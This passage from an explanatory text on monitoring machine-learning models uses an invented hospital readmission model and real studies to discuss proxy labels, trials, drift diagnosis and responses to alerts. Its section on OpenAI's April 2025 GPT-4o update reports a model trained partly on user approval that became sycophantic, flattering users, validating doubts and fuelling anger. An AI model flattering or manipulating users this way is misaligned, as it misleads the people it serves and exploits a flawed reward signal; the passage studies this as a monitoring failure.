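One approach is to measure the goal more directly on a small sample and check whether the proxy still tracks it. For example, each quarter doctors could read the records of 100 flagged patients who returned and judge whether a nurse could have dealt with the cause by phone. They would have said yes for about 38% at release (108 of the 288 who returned despite the calls) and about 20% two years later (65 of 317). Comparing two samples of 100 would detect a fall of that size about three times in four.

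At 15 minutes a record, the review takes 25 hours of a doctor's time each quarter. Its weakness is that it relies on judgement. A doctor who knows that a patient came back may think an opportunity was missed when nobody could have spotted it at the time, and a change in the doctors' opinions would look the same as a change in the patients.

A proxy can also follow the goal well for one group of people and badly for another. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In the health system studied, the software automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for the programme and referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether it would help. The algorithm was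 meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted their care costs for the following year.

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But diagnoses and blood tests showed that Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

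The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, and to differences in treatment by doctors and in trust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' illness. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

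A monitor that compared predicted costs with actual costs would not have raised an alert. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure, illness, separately for each group. The health system already had the data to do the same.

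They also trained three new models, which differed only in their labels: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost label and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions label. Training on alternative labels is therefore a test of a specification that takes little work. The hospital could train a second model on the returns that doctors judged preventable and see how many of the 1,000 names on the nurses' list changed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes *AEquity*, a method that compares candidate labels using a small sample, in this case 1,024 patients.

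According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The new label is still a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. Obermeyer and colleagues also point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. Their comparison of labels doesn't test that assumption. The assumption failed at the hospital, where the flagged patients were as likely to return as before, but fewer of them had a problem that a call could solve.

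### Running a randomised comparison

The most direct way to find out whether the calls still work is to choose at random which flagged patients get one. If p₁ is the return rate without a call and p₂ the rate with one, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The hospital needs about 660 patients in each group to tell 36% from 28.8%. It flags that many in about six weeks and then waits 30 days for the last outcomes. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more patients.

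| What the group wants to know | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| Whether the calls work, if they prevent 20% of returns | 660 |
| Whether the calls work, if they prevent 12% of returns | 1,880 |
| Whether their effect has fallen from 20% to 12% | 8,350, in each of two trials |

The last row shows that a yearly trial is much less useful than it sounds. Even if a trial with 660 patients in each group came out exactly as expected, the 95% range for readmissions avoided per 1,000 calls would run from about 22 to 122, which includes both 72 and 43. The hospital plans to raise an alert when the trial finds no clear difference. With groups of this size, that would happen 62% of the time if the effect had fallen to 12%, but also 20% of the time if nothing had changed. The doctors' review is less conclusive about whether the calls work, but much better at showing that patients' reasons for returning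 have changed.

A real trial shows how far an intervention's effect can differ from its other measures. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a programme much like the hospital's, with 1,386 patients at four Swiss hospitals. The trial used an established risk score to find patients likely to return. Nurses checked the medicines of patients in the intervention group, taught them about their illnesses, planned an appointment with each patient's own doctor, and telephoned about 3 and 14 days after discharge.

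The programme ran almost exactly as planned. Nurses checked medicines for 98% of the intervention group and reached 96% by phone for the first call. Of the patients they reached for the second call, 89% had already seen their doctor. But 21.0% of the intervention group returned unexpectedly or died within 30 days, compared with 19.3% of the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 5.9, which excludes a relative reduction of 20% (3.9 points) but not one of 12% (2.3 points). The 89% would have looked like a success without the control group, but patients in both groups consulted their doctors equally often.

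#### The ethics of withholding a call

Withholding a call is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether calls help. Donzé and colleagues' control patients lost nothing they would otherwise have had, because none of the four hospitals routinely made such calls. Withholding calls is harder to justify at the invented hospital. If its calls prevent a fifth of returns, leaving 660 flagged patients uncalled would lead to about 48 more readmissions.

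The nurses could use the spare time to call the next 660 patients on the list. If 20% of those patients would otherwise be readmitted and the calls worked as well for them, this would prevent about 26 readmissions and reduce the trial's net increase in readmissions to about 21. The trial could instead leave only one flagged patient in ten uncalled. It would then need about 380 uncalled patients instead of 660, but would take nearly four months. A third design would randomise only patients near the cut-off. That is easier to defend, but the result applies only to those patients, as with a regression discontinuity design.

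Not running a trial is also risky, because the group might spend years on calls that do nothing, using nurses who could have helped patients in another way. An intervention that seems harmless can also do harm. In the Swiss trial, 4.6% of the intervention group died within 30 days, compared with 2.6% of the control group (p = 0.04). This was one of many secondary results, so it may well be due to chance, but only a controlled comparison could have revealed the possible harm.

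Asking for consent protects patients but changes who takes part. In the Swiss trial, 1,012 people declined, and the researchers excluded another 644 who had cognitive impairment or couldn't give consent. These 1,656 people outnumber those who took part. A list of high-risk patients will include many frail and confused people, and a trial that leaves them out may not show whether calls help them.

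### A trial with the wrong outcome: the GPT-4o update

A randomised comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

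OpenAI adjusts its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

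Before release, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test against the old version, the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although some were more concerned about its tone and style. Their testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had already discussed that risk, and its written principles for the model discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it.

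Despite a vague complaint, the company released the update because the signals from users were positive. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

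The company relied on users' approval as a proxy for usefulness both to train the model and to judge the result, so the A/B test was poorly suited to reveal that the training had gone wrong. In its first statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The hospital would make the same mistake if it ran a perfect trial of its calls but measured only whether patients enjoyed them.

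OpenAI says it will now block a release because of testers' impressions even when the A/B test looks good. This should catch some faults that existing tests don't measure, but it will also delay some good updates. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to judge how seriously to take such a warning. It is reasonable to investigate it. If several nurses said that the hospital's list felt wrong, a doctor could read 50 of the flagged patients' records before anyone decided what to do.

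### Having experts relabel a sample

Under the hospital's plan, a doctor checks 50 recent labels against the current goal every quarter. The check relies on the doctor applying a stable standard, but people may work out what they want only as they look at examples.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine practitioners who build products with language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks on a model's output. The model in their example picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants graded some of its outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

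The researchers describe two kinds of criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them at first rejected any output with even one extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also gave some outputs a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

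The participants also disagreed about what their shared rule against hashtags in the output meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one thought the model should leave the company out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched only the second person's grades.

Graders may have loosened a standard because they realised the strict rule was never important, in which case the new standard is better, or because they became used to the model's mistakes, in which case a real fault would gradually disappear from the monitoring figures. The grades alone can't show which happened. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would keep changing even with more time, because they depend on the outputs people see. Their study couldn't test this because it covered only nine experienced developers in single sessions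 and no system in live use.

The hospital can guard against the problem by having two doctors label each case separately, without seeing the model's score or the existing label. It can also mix 20 cases from earlier quarters into each batch. If the doctors label those old cases differently than before, their standards have changed, and the group should discuss whether the written rule needs to change too. If the doctors label the old cases the same way but find errors in the existing labels on the new ones, the clerks have probably started applying the rule differently.

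These precautions more than double the time the doctors need. The check also misses faults outside the labels, such as a list that is too long for the number of nurses. And if the doctors draw cases only from the flagged patients, they won't find people the model should have flagged but didn't.

### Counting overrides, appeals and complaints

The people who use a model's output often notice a fault before anyone measures it. The hospital's software could let nurses skip a flagged patient, add one who isn't on the list, or tick a box when they find nothing to help with. Suppose nurses tick that box after 30% of conversations at release and 40% two years later. With about 185 conversations a week, a sudden rise of that size would be distinguishable from chance variation within a week or two. Recording these responses would take almost no effort and would give the earliest sign that the calls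 had lost their effect.

But a low number of overrides doesn't show that the specification is right. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made most of the enrolment decisions and could see more about each patient than the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. So even doctors who were free to override the algorithm corrected little or none of its bias. Overrides can also become rarer because staff are busy or have stopped expecting anyone to read their comments.

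Complaints have a more serious gap, because people can complain only about decisions they know about. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, imagines a start-up that sells automatic transcripts and learns how well its model is doing only from customer complaints. One customer reports that the software got medical diagnoses wrong, and another that its transcripts of African American vernacular speakers were barely intelligible. Those customers could read the transcripts, but a hospital patient who never gets a call doesn't know there was a list, so the people a wrong label harms most may never complain.

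Appeals against a decision, such as a refused loan, provide better evidence than complaints because someone examines each case again. An organisation should record how many people appeal, how many appeals succeed, and why they succeed. It should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, since people with less time or money are less likely to appeal. For the hospital, this would mean reading the records of some patients who weren't flagged but later returned.

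### Reviewing the specification when something changes

Some specification faults are predictable because somebody announces the change that causes them. Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), reprinted in Stoyanovich's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), describes "emergent bias", which appears after a system is finished because knowledge, users or values have changed. Its hypothetical example is a reservation system for airlines that all fly domestic routes. The system ranks trips higher if the passenger stays with one airline throughout, which is fair among those airlines. If the system expands to include international airlines, which fly few domestic connections, the unchanged rule puts them at a disadvantage.

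The hospital can keep a list of events that trigger a review, such as a new payment rule, the takeover of another hospital, or a change in what nurses may do on the phone. After each one, the specification's owner checks whether the model still predicts the right thing for the right patients, and whether the labels and the measure of success still fit the goal. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* presents a checklist, piloted on models of 30-day readmission, that includes checking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. Checking this for the hospital's model before release would have exposed the difference between all returns and preventable ones.

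Each review takes a few hours, but staff must first notice the event and tell the right person. If hospital pharmacists started checking every patient's medicines before discharge, the calls might lose much of their purpose, but the pharmacists might not know that a model was involved. Nobody would announce a slow change in why patients return. The group should therefore also review the specification on a fixed date each year, using the results of the doctors' review and the nurses' comments.

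### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

Much of a language model's specification is its prompt, the written instructions that developers give it. Developers rarely write down everything they want, because they expect the model to fill the gaps sensibly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well this works. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements and checked the outputs against all of them, using small programs and other language models as judges. The judging models agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

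In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7%) and much worse on those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. On average, a model met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt didn't state it.

A model's guesses about unstated requirements can change when the model is updated, which is a bigger problem for monitoring. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim. A developer who tested only the requirements stated in the prompt would have missed this change.

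Suppose the hospital uses a language model to summarise each patient's record for the nurse. The prompt specifies diagnoses and medicines. The model has also always mentioned when a patient needs an interpreter, although the prompt doesn't require it. After an update, the model might stop mentioning this and still pass every test of the written instructions. If ten such unwritten requirements matter, and each has an independent 5.9% chance of being met much less often after an update, the chance that this happens to at least one is 1 − 0.941¹⁰, or about 46%.

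Writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4o and one version of Llama met 98.7% of requirements on average when the prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them whenever the prompt or the model changes. This takes more work than testing the prompt alone, and it can't catch a requirement that nobody thought to list. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may follow long instructions better, but a new version can still behave differently where the instructions leave a choice.

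The gap can be wider for agents, which carry out many steps between the request and the result. Yang and colleagues also tested an agent that builds websites, using a prompt that developers had shared online. The sites met only 44% of the listed requirements on average, and the best automatic rewriting of the prompt raised this to 54%. A team that counted a site as a success if it loaded without errors could miss most of those failures. In the 2026 experiments by Yan and colleagues, coding agents usually wrote less faithful code when they learned a design bit by bit. This suggests that an agent may complete each request as stated and still produce a program that differs from what the user wanted. Checks on each step won't reveal this, so someone has to compare the finished program with the whole design.

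### When people disagree about the goal

All these procedures compare the specification with a goal, but people often disagree about the goal. The hospital's finance office may want fewer penalties while its doctors want healthier patients, and some patients may prefer a night under observation to a worrying night at home. If there is no single right goal, a critic could say that a "specification fault" is just a specification that someone dislikes.

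The cases in this section partly support the objection. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label in one respect, because the programme existed partly to save money. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted incompatible things from the same rule about hashtags. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, that no single default can suit every preference among the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

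People who disagree about the goal can still agree that a system is failing. The hospital can calculate its results under each version of the goal. If observation stays count as readmissions, the calls used to prevent 72 readmissions a month and now prevent 43. If they don't count, and still make up a sixth of returns, the figures are 60 and 36. Either way, the calls have lost 40% of their effect, so the finance office and the doctors both have reason to act.

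When the versions lead to different conclusions, the calculation shows how much the choice between them matters. Obermeyer and colleagues compared models trained on different labels, all defensible. The models were similarly accurate, but one selected nearly twice the share of Black patients that another did. Because the choice can have such consequences, the hospital should name the person who makes it, rather than leave it to whichever engineer picks the outcome column. It should also record the reasons and any dissent, and consult those affected. Donzé and colleagues consulted patients on a small scale by including two in the group that reviewed the trial's educational leaflets.

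This makes the disagreement visible but doesn't settle it. A trial can measure how many readmissions the hospital's calls prevent, but not whether sparing one patient a week-long hospital stay is worth more than giving several others a night under observation.

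## From an alert to its cause, its effect on the goal and a response

Once the hospital group has decided what its calls are for, staff can judge an alert by how the change behind it affects that goal. They confirm that the change is real, find its cause, estimate how many readmissions it could affect, choose a response and record it.

Staff need to know the cause of an alert before they respond, because the same alert can call for different actions. At the shop described by Leest and colleagues, for example, a drop in page visits might require the engineer to wait out a marketing campaign, retrain the model because of a competitor's sale, or repair the logs.

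### Confirming the change

Some alerts come from a fault in the monitor. Suppose the hospital's software calculates the return rate of flagged patients 20 days after discharge instead of 30. If patients return at an even pace over the 30 days, the rate appears to be 19.2% instead of 28.8%, below the plan's limit of 26%. Staff can catch this error by checking the dates and the number of records used in the calculation.

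Other alerts are due to chance, and repeating the test on new data will usually identify them. Only about one in 20 of the features that trigger a false alarm today in a test at the 5% level will do so again tomorrow, if the reference sample is large and the two days' patients are unrelated.

Waiting for a second day of data means another 333 patients pass through a system that may be broken. If a precaution is easy to take and reverse, staff should take it before waiting for more data. For example, nurses can choose patients by hand for a day while an engineer checks the feed.

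### Finding the cause

To tell the explanations apart, the shop's engineer needs facts that the model never receives, such as when each data source was last refreshed, which jobs reported errors, and when marketing ran its campaigns. Leest and colleagues call this information context, and their survey classifies the context used in 94 studies. Some of it concerns the outside world, such as holidays or the weather, and some concerns the technical system. Current conditions and results were used in 39 studies, groups or connections (such as which table feeds which feature) in 34, and expectations (such as the rule that nobody can be active for more than 168 hours a week) in 45. Some studies used more than one kind.

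The survey includes a hypothetical investigation at the shop. The number of discount offers, which depends on the model's predictions, rises by 22% in a week. Marketing can't explain the rise, and the outcomes won't be known for a month. The team retrained the model four days earlier, so it should be up to date. But average user activity has fallen, which makes customers look more likely to leave.

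The engineers first check for outside causes. Users' ages haven't changed, and there was no public holiday. A competitor's campaign would probably have affected some groups more than others, but activity has fallen equally in all of them. The engineers then trace the activity figures back to a table of user sessions and find a message about new tracking software, which stores session length in a new field and leaves the old field empty for about 35% of events. The shop's software discards sessions with no length. When the engineers run the model on a copy of the data from before the update, activity, risk scores and offers return to normal.

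That result is good evidence, but the old copy would also remove the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. Recalculating current activity from the new field would be a stronger test.

Few of the studies used the kinds of information that helped find the cause in this case. Four used messages about changes to the data processing, and three traced the path of data through it. The hospital could easily record changes in a shared log of new clinics, forms and software releases, so that staff can look up what changed just before an alert.

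Engineers can separate software faults from drift by replaying old records. They save 1,000 discharge records with the model's scores and run those records through the live software every day. If a score changes, the cause must be the model or the software, because the records are the same.

Language models can get worse for the same reason. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 attributed a period of degraded answers from its Claude models to faults in how the company served them, not to drift. Retraining would not fix such faults. Replaying saved questions can help find them, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so engineers have to compare average quality over many answers.

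Staff can also prepare for some causes in advance. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes that experts list events that might affect a model and estimate how each would change the data. After an alert, software calculates how well each event explains the new records.

Suppose the hospital's list includes a fault that puts zeros in the field for earlier stays in a quarter of records. The share of patients who appear to have had no earlier stays would then rise from 60% to 70%. If 70 of the next 100 records show none, the ratio of the two probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is

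(0.70/0.60)⁷⁰ × (0.30/0.40)³⁰ ≈ 8.7

The records are 8.7 times as likely if the fault has occurred as if nothing has changed, which is above the threshold of 5 that the researchers used in their simulations. But an influx of healthy young patients might also raise the share to 70%, and would get the same score unless the experts had included another field, such as age. The method can't identify an event that nobody listed. The paper tests it only on simulated events, where it worked best when the experts' estimates were accurate and confident.

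### Dividing a loss of performance

When outcomes arrive, engineers can calculate how much of a loss comes from a change in the patients, P(X), and how much from a change in what happens to similar patients, P(Y|X). Suppose the hospital follows a random sample of flagged patients whom nobody called. As before, a flag is an error if the patient doesn't return.

| | Heart-failure patients | Other patients | All flagged patients |
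|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the list before | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Error rate before | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| Share of the list now | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Error rate now | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The error rate has risen by 6 points, from 64% to 70%. With the new mix of patients and the old error rates, the overall rate would have been 66%, so the change in P(X) seems to account for 2 points and the change in P(Y|X) for the other 4. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls this the standard two-way decomposition. But the result depends on the order of the steps. With the old mix and the new error rates, the overall rate would be 70%, so the change in P(Y|X) would account for all 6 points.

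Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new error rates on a shared mix of patients instead. If p(x) is how common a kind of patient was before and q(x) is how common it is now, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

For heart-failure patients this is 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.24. It is also 0.24 for the others, so the shared mix is half and half. The calculation then has three steps:

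1. Move from the old mix to the shared mix at the old error rates. The error rate rises from 64% to 65%, so P(X) accounts for 1 point.
2. Change to the new error rates while keeping the shared mix. The error rate rises from 65% to 70%, so P(Y|X) accounts for 5 points.
3. Move from the shared mix to the new mix at the new error rates. The error rate stays at 70%, so this step adds nothing.

The shared mix is also a choice, and Cai and colleagues list other definitions that would work. In their experiments, the conclusions depended little on which one they used.

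The method is most useful when some new patients have no counterparts in the old data. If the group took over a kidney hospital and dialysis patients appeared on the list for the first time, nobody would know the model's old error rate for them, so it would make no sense to say that the rate had changed. The method gives dialysis patients no weight in the shared mix, so it counts any extra errors among them in step 3.

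When records have many fields, engineers estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old records from new ones. Each record's weight is proportional to the estimated probability that it belongs to the other group.

Each step calls for a different remedy. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts employment, trained on data from West Virginia, which is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If most of the loss is in step 1, engineers can reweight the West Virginia records to resemble Maryland's population and refit the model. If it is in step 2, they may need many new records from Maryland, or a new field that explains why similar people have different outcomes in the two states. If it is in step 3, they should collect records from the groups that were rare in West Virginia.

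The average can hide where the loss occurred. In the hospital's table, the error rate rose by 10 points for heart-failure patients and not at all for the others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method called SHIFT, which searches for such subgroups and then for the fields that best explain their loss. An expert first sets the smallest group and the smallest loss worth finding, which should reduce trivial results.

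Engineers need to rule out data faults before they interpret any of these calculations, because a fault can look like concept drift. In the earlier example, 8% of patients with no earlier stays returned, compared with 14% of those with one or two and 30% of those with more. If a software fault records zero earlier stays for a quarter of patients, some higher-risk patients join the group with none, and its return rate rises to 9.4%. The calculation would attribute the rise to P(Y|X), although no patient's risk has changed.

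#### Which part usually dominates

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues used the shared-mix method on tabular data, which has rows and columns like the hospital's records. Their US census and traffic data included 169 pairs of populations in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy when moved from one to the other. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. For example, an income model lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from changes in P(Y|X).

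The researchers suspect that missing fields are the reason. A census record doesn't describe the local economy, so people with the same record can have different incomes in different places. The hospital's discharge records also don't show who attends the heart-failure clinic. If staff added attendance to the records, a retrained model could predict a lower risk for the patients who attend.

But most of these comparisons were between places, while a monitor compares the same place at different times. The paper illustrates only one change over time, in which a model of public health coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017. The change in P(Y|X) accounted for only 13% of that loss, so the hospital shouldn't assume that either part dominates.

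Choosing an algorithm designed to withstand change also doesn't remove the need for the diagnosis. In a revised version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), such algorithms did no better than ordinary ones over 60,000 configurations.

### Estimating the effect on the goal

A loss of accuracy still isn't a loss of readmissions avoided. To get from one to the other, staff find the condition in the goal tree that has changed and recalculate the top line. Consider three alerts, each at a time when nothing else is wrong:

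- **More young patients.** The share of patients under 40 rises from 15% to 20%. They replace middle-aged patients who were just as unlikely to return, so the 1,000 patients at highest risk are of the same kinds as before.
- **The heart-failure clinic.** The return rate of flagged patients after the calls falls from 28.8% to 24%, because only 30% would now return without a call.
- **Fewer preventable returns.** In the doctors' quarterly review of 100 returns, the number that a nurse could have dealt with falls from 38 to 20. The calls now prevent 12% of returns instead of 20%.

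The table's last column gives the size of each change as a number of standard errors, calculated from a month's 10,000 discharges, a month's 1,000 flagged patients and the 100 reviewed records.

| Alert | Calculation | Readmissions avoided a month | Loss | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer preventable returns | 1,000 × 0.36 × 0.12 | 43 | 29 | 2.8 |
| Heart-failure clinic | 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 60 | 12 | 3.4 |
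| More young patients | 1,000 × 0.36 × 0.20 | 72 | 0 | 9.3 |

If staff sorted their alerts by p-value, they would rank them in reverse order of harm and investigate the most harmful one last. Chance would produce the change in young patients less than once in a billion billion comparisons, but that change doesn't affect the calls.

Statistical strength also depends on which measure staff use, even when the harm is the same. The fall in preventable returns scores 2.8 in the doctors' review, but only 2.0 in the return rate after the calls, which isn't enough to trigger the plan's alert. It would score about 4.2 in a month of the nurses' notes on whether they found anything to help with.

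The estimates of harm depend on assumptions that staff should check. A 24% return rate could also mean that 36% of patients would still return without a call and that the calls now prevent a third of those returns, or 120 a month. The clinic is the more likely explanation if it opened just before the fall and only heart-failure patients improved.

The figure of 43 for the other harmful change holds only if the calls still prevent 40% of the returns they can affect. The review covered only 100 records, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 25 to 60.

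Changes can also hide each other. If the clinic opened and the calls became less effective at the same time, the return rate after the calls would be 0.30 × 0.88, or 26.4%. This is within the plan's range of 26–32%, so that indicator would raise no alert, even though the calls would prevent only 36 readmissions a month.

The amount that staff can recover may differ from the loss. The clinic is good for patients, since 60 fewer flagged patients a month would return even if nobody called them. The calls therefore prevent 12 fewer readmissions. Staff can't recover all 12, and they wouldn't want to close the clinic to do so, but they can move the calls to people who need them more. If a retrained model flagged patients of whom 33% would return, the calls would prevent 66 readmissions, a gain of 6. If a model trained on preventable returns found 150 of them among its 1,000 patients instead of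 108, the calls would prevent 60 readmissions instead of 43, a gain of 17. For a data fault, engineers can use counterfactual model testing to estimate the gain from a repair.

### Choosing a response

| Cause | Hospital example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless or temporary change | More young patients | Wait, and set a date to check again |
| Broken data | Scales that report pounds | Repair the feed, correct the stored records and score the affected patients again |
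| A faulty new version of the model or software | A list in alphabetical order | Roll back to the last version that worked |
| A lasting change in patients or outcomes, with labels that still fit the goal | The heart-failure clinic | Retrain on newer outcomes |
| Use in conditions where the model is poor or untested | Maternity patients on the list | Restrict use until there is evidence that it works there |
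| Labels or a measure of success that don't fit the goal | A label that counts unpreventable returns | Rewrite the specification, relabel the records and retrain |
| No available repair makes the model better than the alternative | A list no better than the nurses' own choice | Withdraw the model |

The right response also depends on how long the change will last. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest and colleagues suggest that a team might bring back an earlier model when an old pattern returns, retrain completely after an abrupt change, and use a simpler model during a temporary one. If the hospital retrained on outcomes from the month of the clinic strike, for example, its model would overestimate every patient's risk once the clinics reopened.

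Rolling back is quick, but it helps only if the old version suits current conditions. It would fix the alphabetical list but wouldn't help with the clinic, because the old model also learned from patients who had no clinic to go to.

To decide whether to withdraw a model, staff need to know what would replace it. Suppose 25% of the patients nurses choose by hand would be readmitted without a call. If calls prevented a fifth of those readmissions, they would avoid 50 a month. If a broken feed made the model's list no better than a random one, calls to the patients on it would avoid only 24 (1,000 × 0.12 × 0.20). The nurses should therefore choose by hand until the feed is repaired. After the clinic opens, they should keep using the model's list, because it still avoids 60.

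#### Retraining on the wrong target

If the specification is wrong, retraining can raise a model's scores while making the results worse. Retraining is still tempting because a team can automate it and the scores usually improve. Suppose the group responds to the fall in preventable returns by retraining its model on the latest readmissions. Of the patients on the new list, 38% would return, compared with 36% on the old one, so the model looks better. But the easiest returns to predict are now those of very ill patients whom a phone call can't help. If the number of preventable returns on the list falls from 108 to 95, the calls avoid 38 readmissions a month instead of 43.

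The calls can make this worse. For example, two kinds of flagged patient might both return 36% of the time without a call. The first kind returns because of confusion over medicines, and a call prevents 40% of those returns. The second kind returns because of an illness that a call can't change. With calls, the recorded return rates are 21.6% for the confused patients and 36% for the ill ones. A model that learns from these outcomes without allowing for the calls will rank the confused patients lower, and some of them will drop off the list because the calls were helping them.

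Retraining can also remove the evidence of the fault. Engineers often replace the reference data when they release a new model, so later comparisons use data from the faulty period as the baseline. The hospital should keep the original reference data and the doctors' earlier reviews and, before each retraining, check whether the labels still fit the goal.

### Recording the decision and limiting alerts

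A useful record includes the evidence for the cause, the explanations that staff ruled out, the expected effect on the goal, and the person who chose the response. It should also include a prediction that staff can check. For instance, after retraining the clinic's model, the group might expect that 33% of flagged patients would return if nobody called them. If the calls still prevent a fifth of those returns, the observed rate should rise from 24% to about 26.4%. If it doesn't, either the diagnosis or the repair was wrong.

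According to the survey by Leest and colleagues, engineers often write monitoring rules based on their own judgement and document them only in chat messages or personal notes. Other teams then can't reuse what those engineers learned.

Poor records also contribute to alert fatigue, in which people receive so many unimportant alerts that they stop responding properly. *Expert Monitoring* draws on two earlier interview studies of machine-learning engineers, who relied mainly on human judgement and on-call rotas rather than automatic drift detection and repair. The person on call often had little or no part in building the model. One engineer said, "The pain point is dealing with that alert fatigue", and added that it took expertise in the field to know when to act. Interviews like these explain the problem well but can't show how common it is.

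On the hospital's figures, 200 daily tests at the 5% level would produce about 300 false alarms a month. If one harmful change raised one alert in that month, only one of about 300 alerts would matter. At 15 minutes per alert, staff would spend about 75 hours checking the false alarms.

A correction for repeated tests would remove most of them, and staff can use what they already know to reduce the rest. If one broken feed changes 30 features, the software should send one message about the feed instead of 30. Staff can also silence an alert with a known, harmless cause, such as the rise in young patients. They should set an end date and a limit for the silence, because otherwise a later fault in the same field might go unnoticed.

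### Updating a safety case in operation

In a safety-critical system, an alert can undermine the safety case, the argument that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers attach safety performance indicators to claims in this argument. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the engineers have to reconsider the claim.

Suppose the hospital claims in its safety case that the model rates patients with advanced heart failure among the safest tenth less than once in 10,000 patients. The evidence is that the model made no such error in the 30,000 patients checked. The indicator is the number of these errors, and its threshold is one, because even one would leave too little evidence for the claim.

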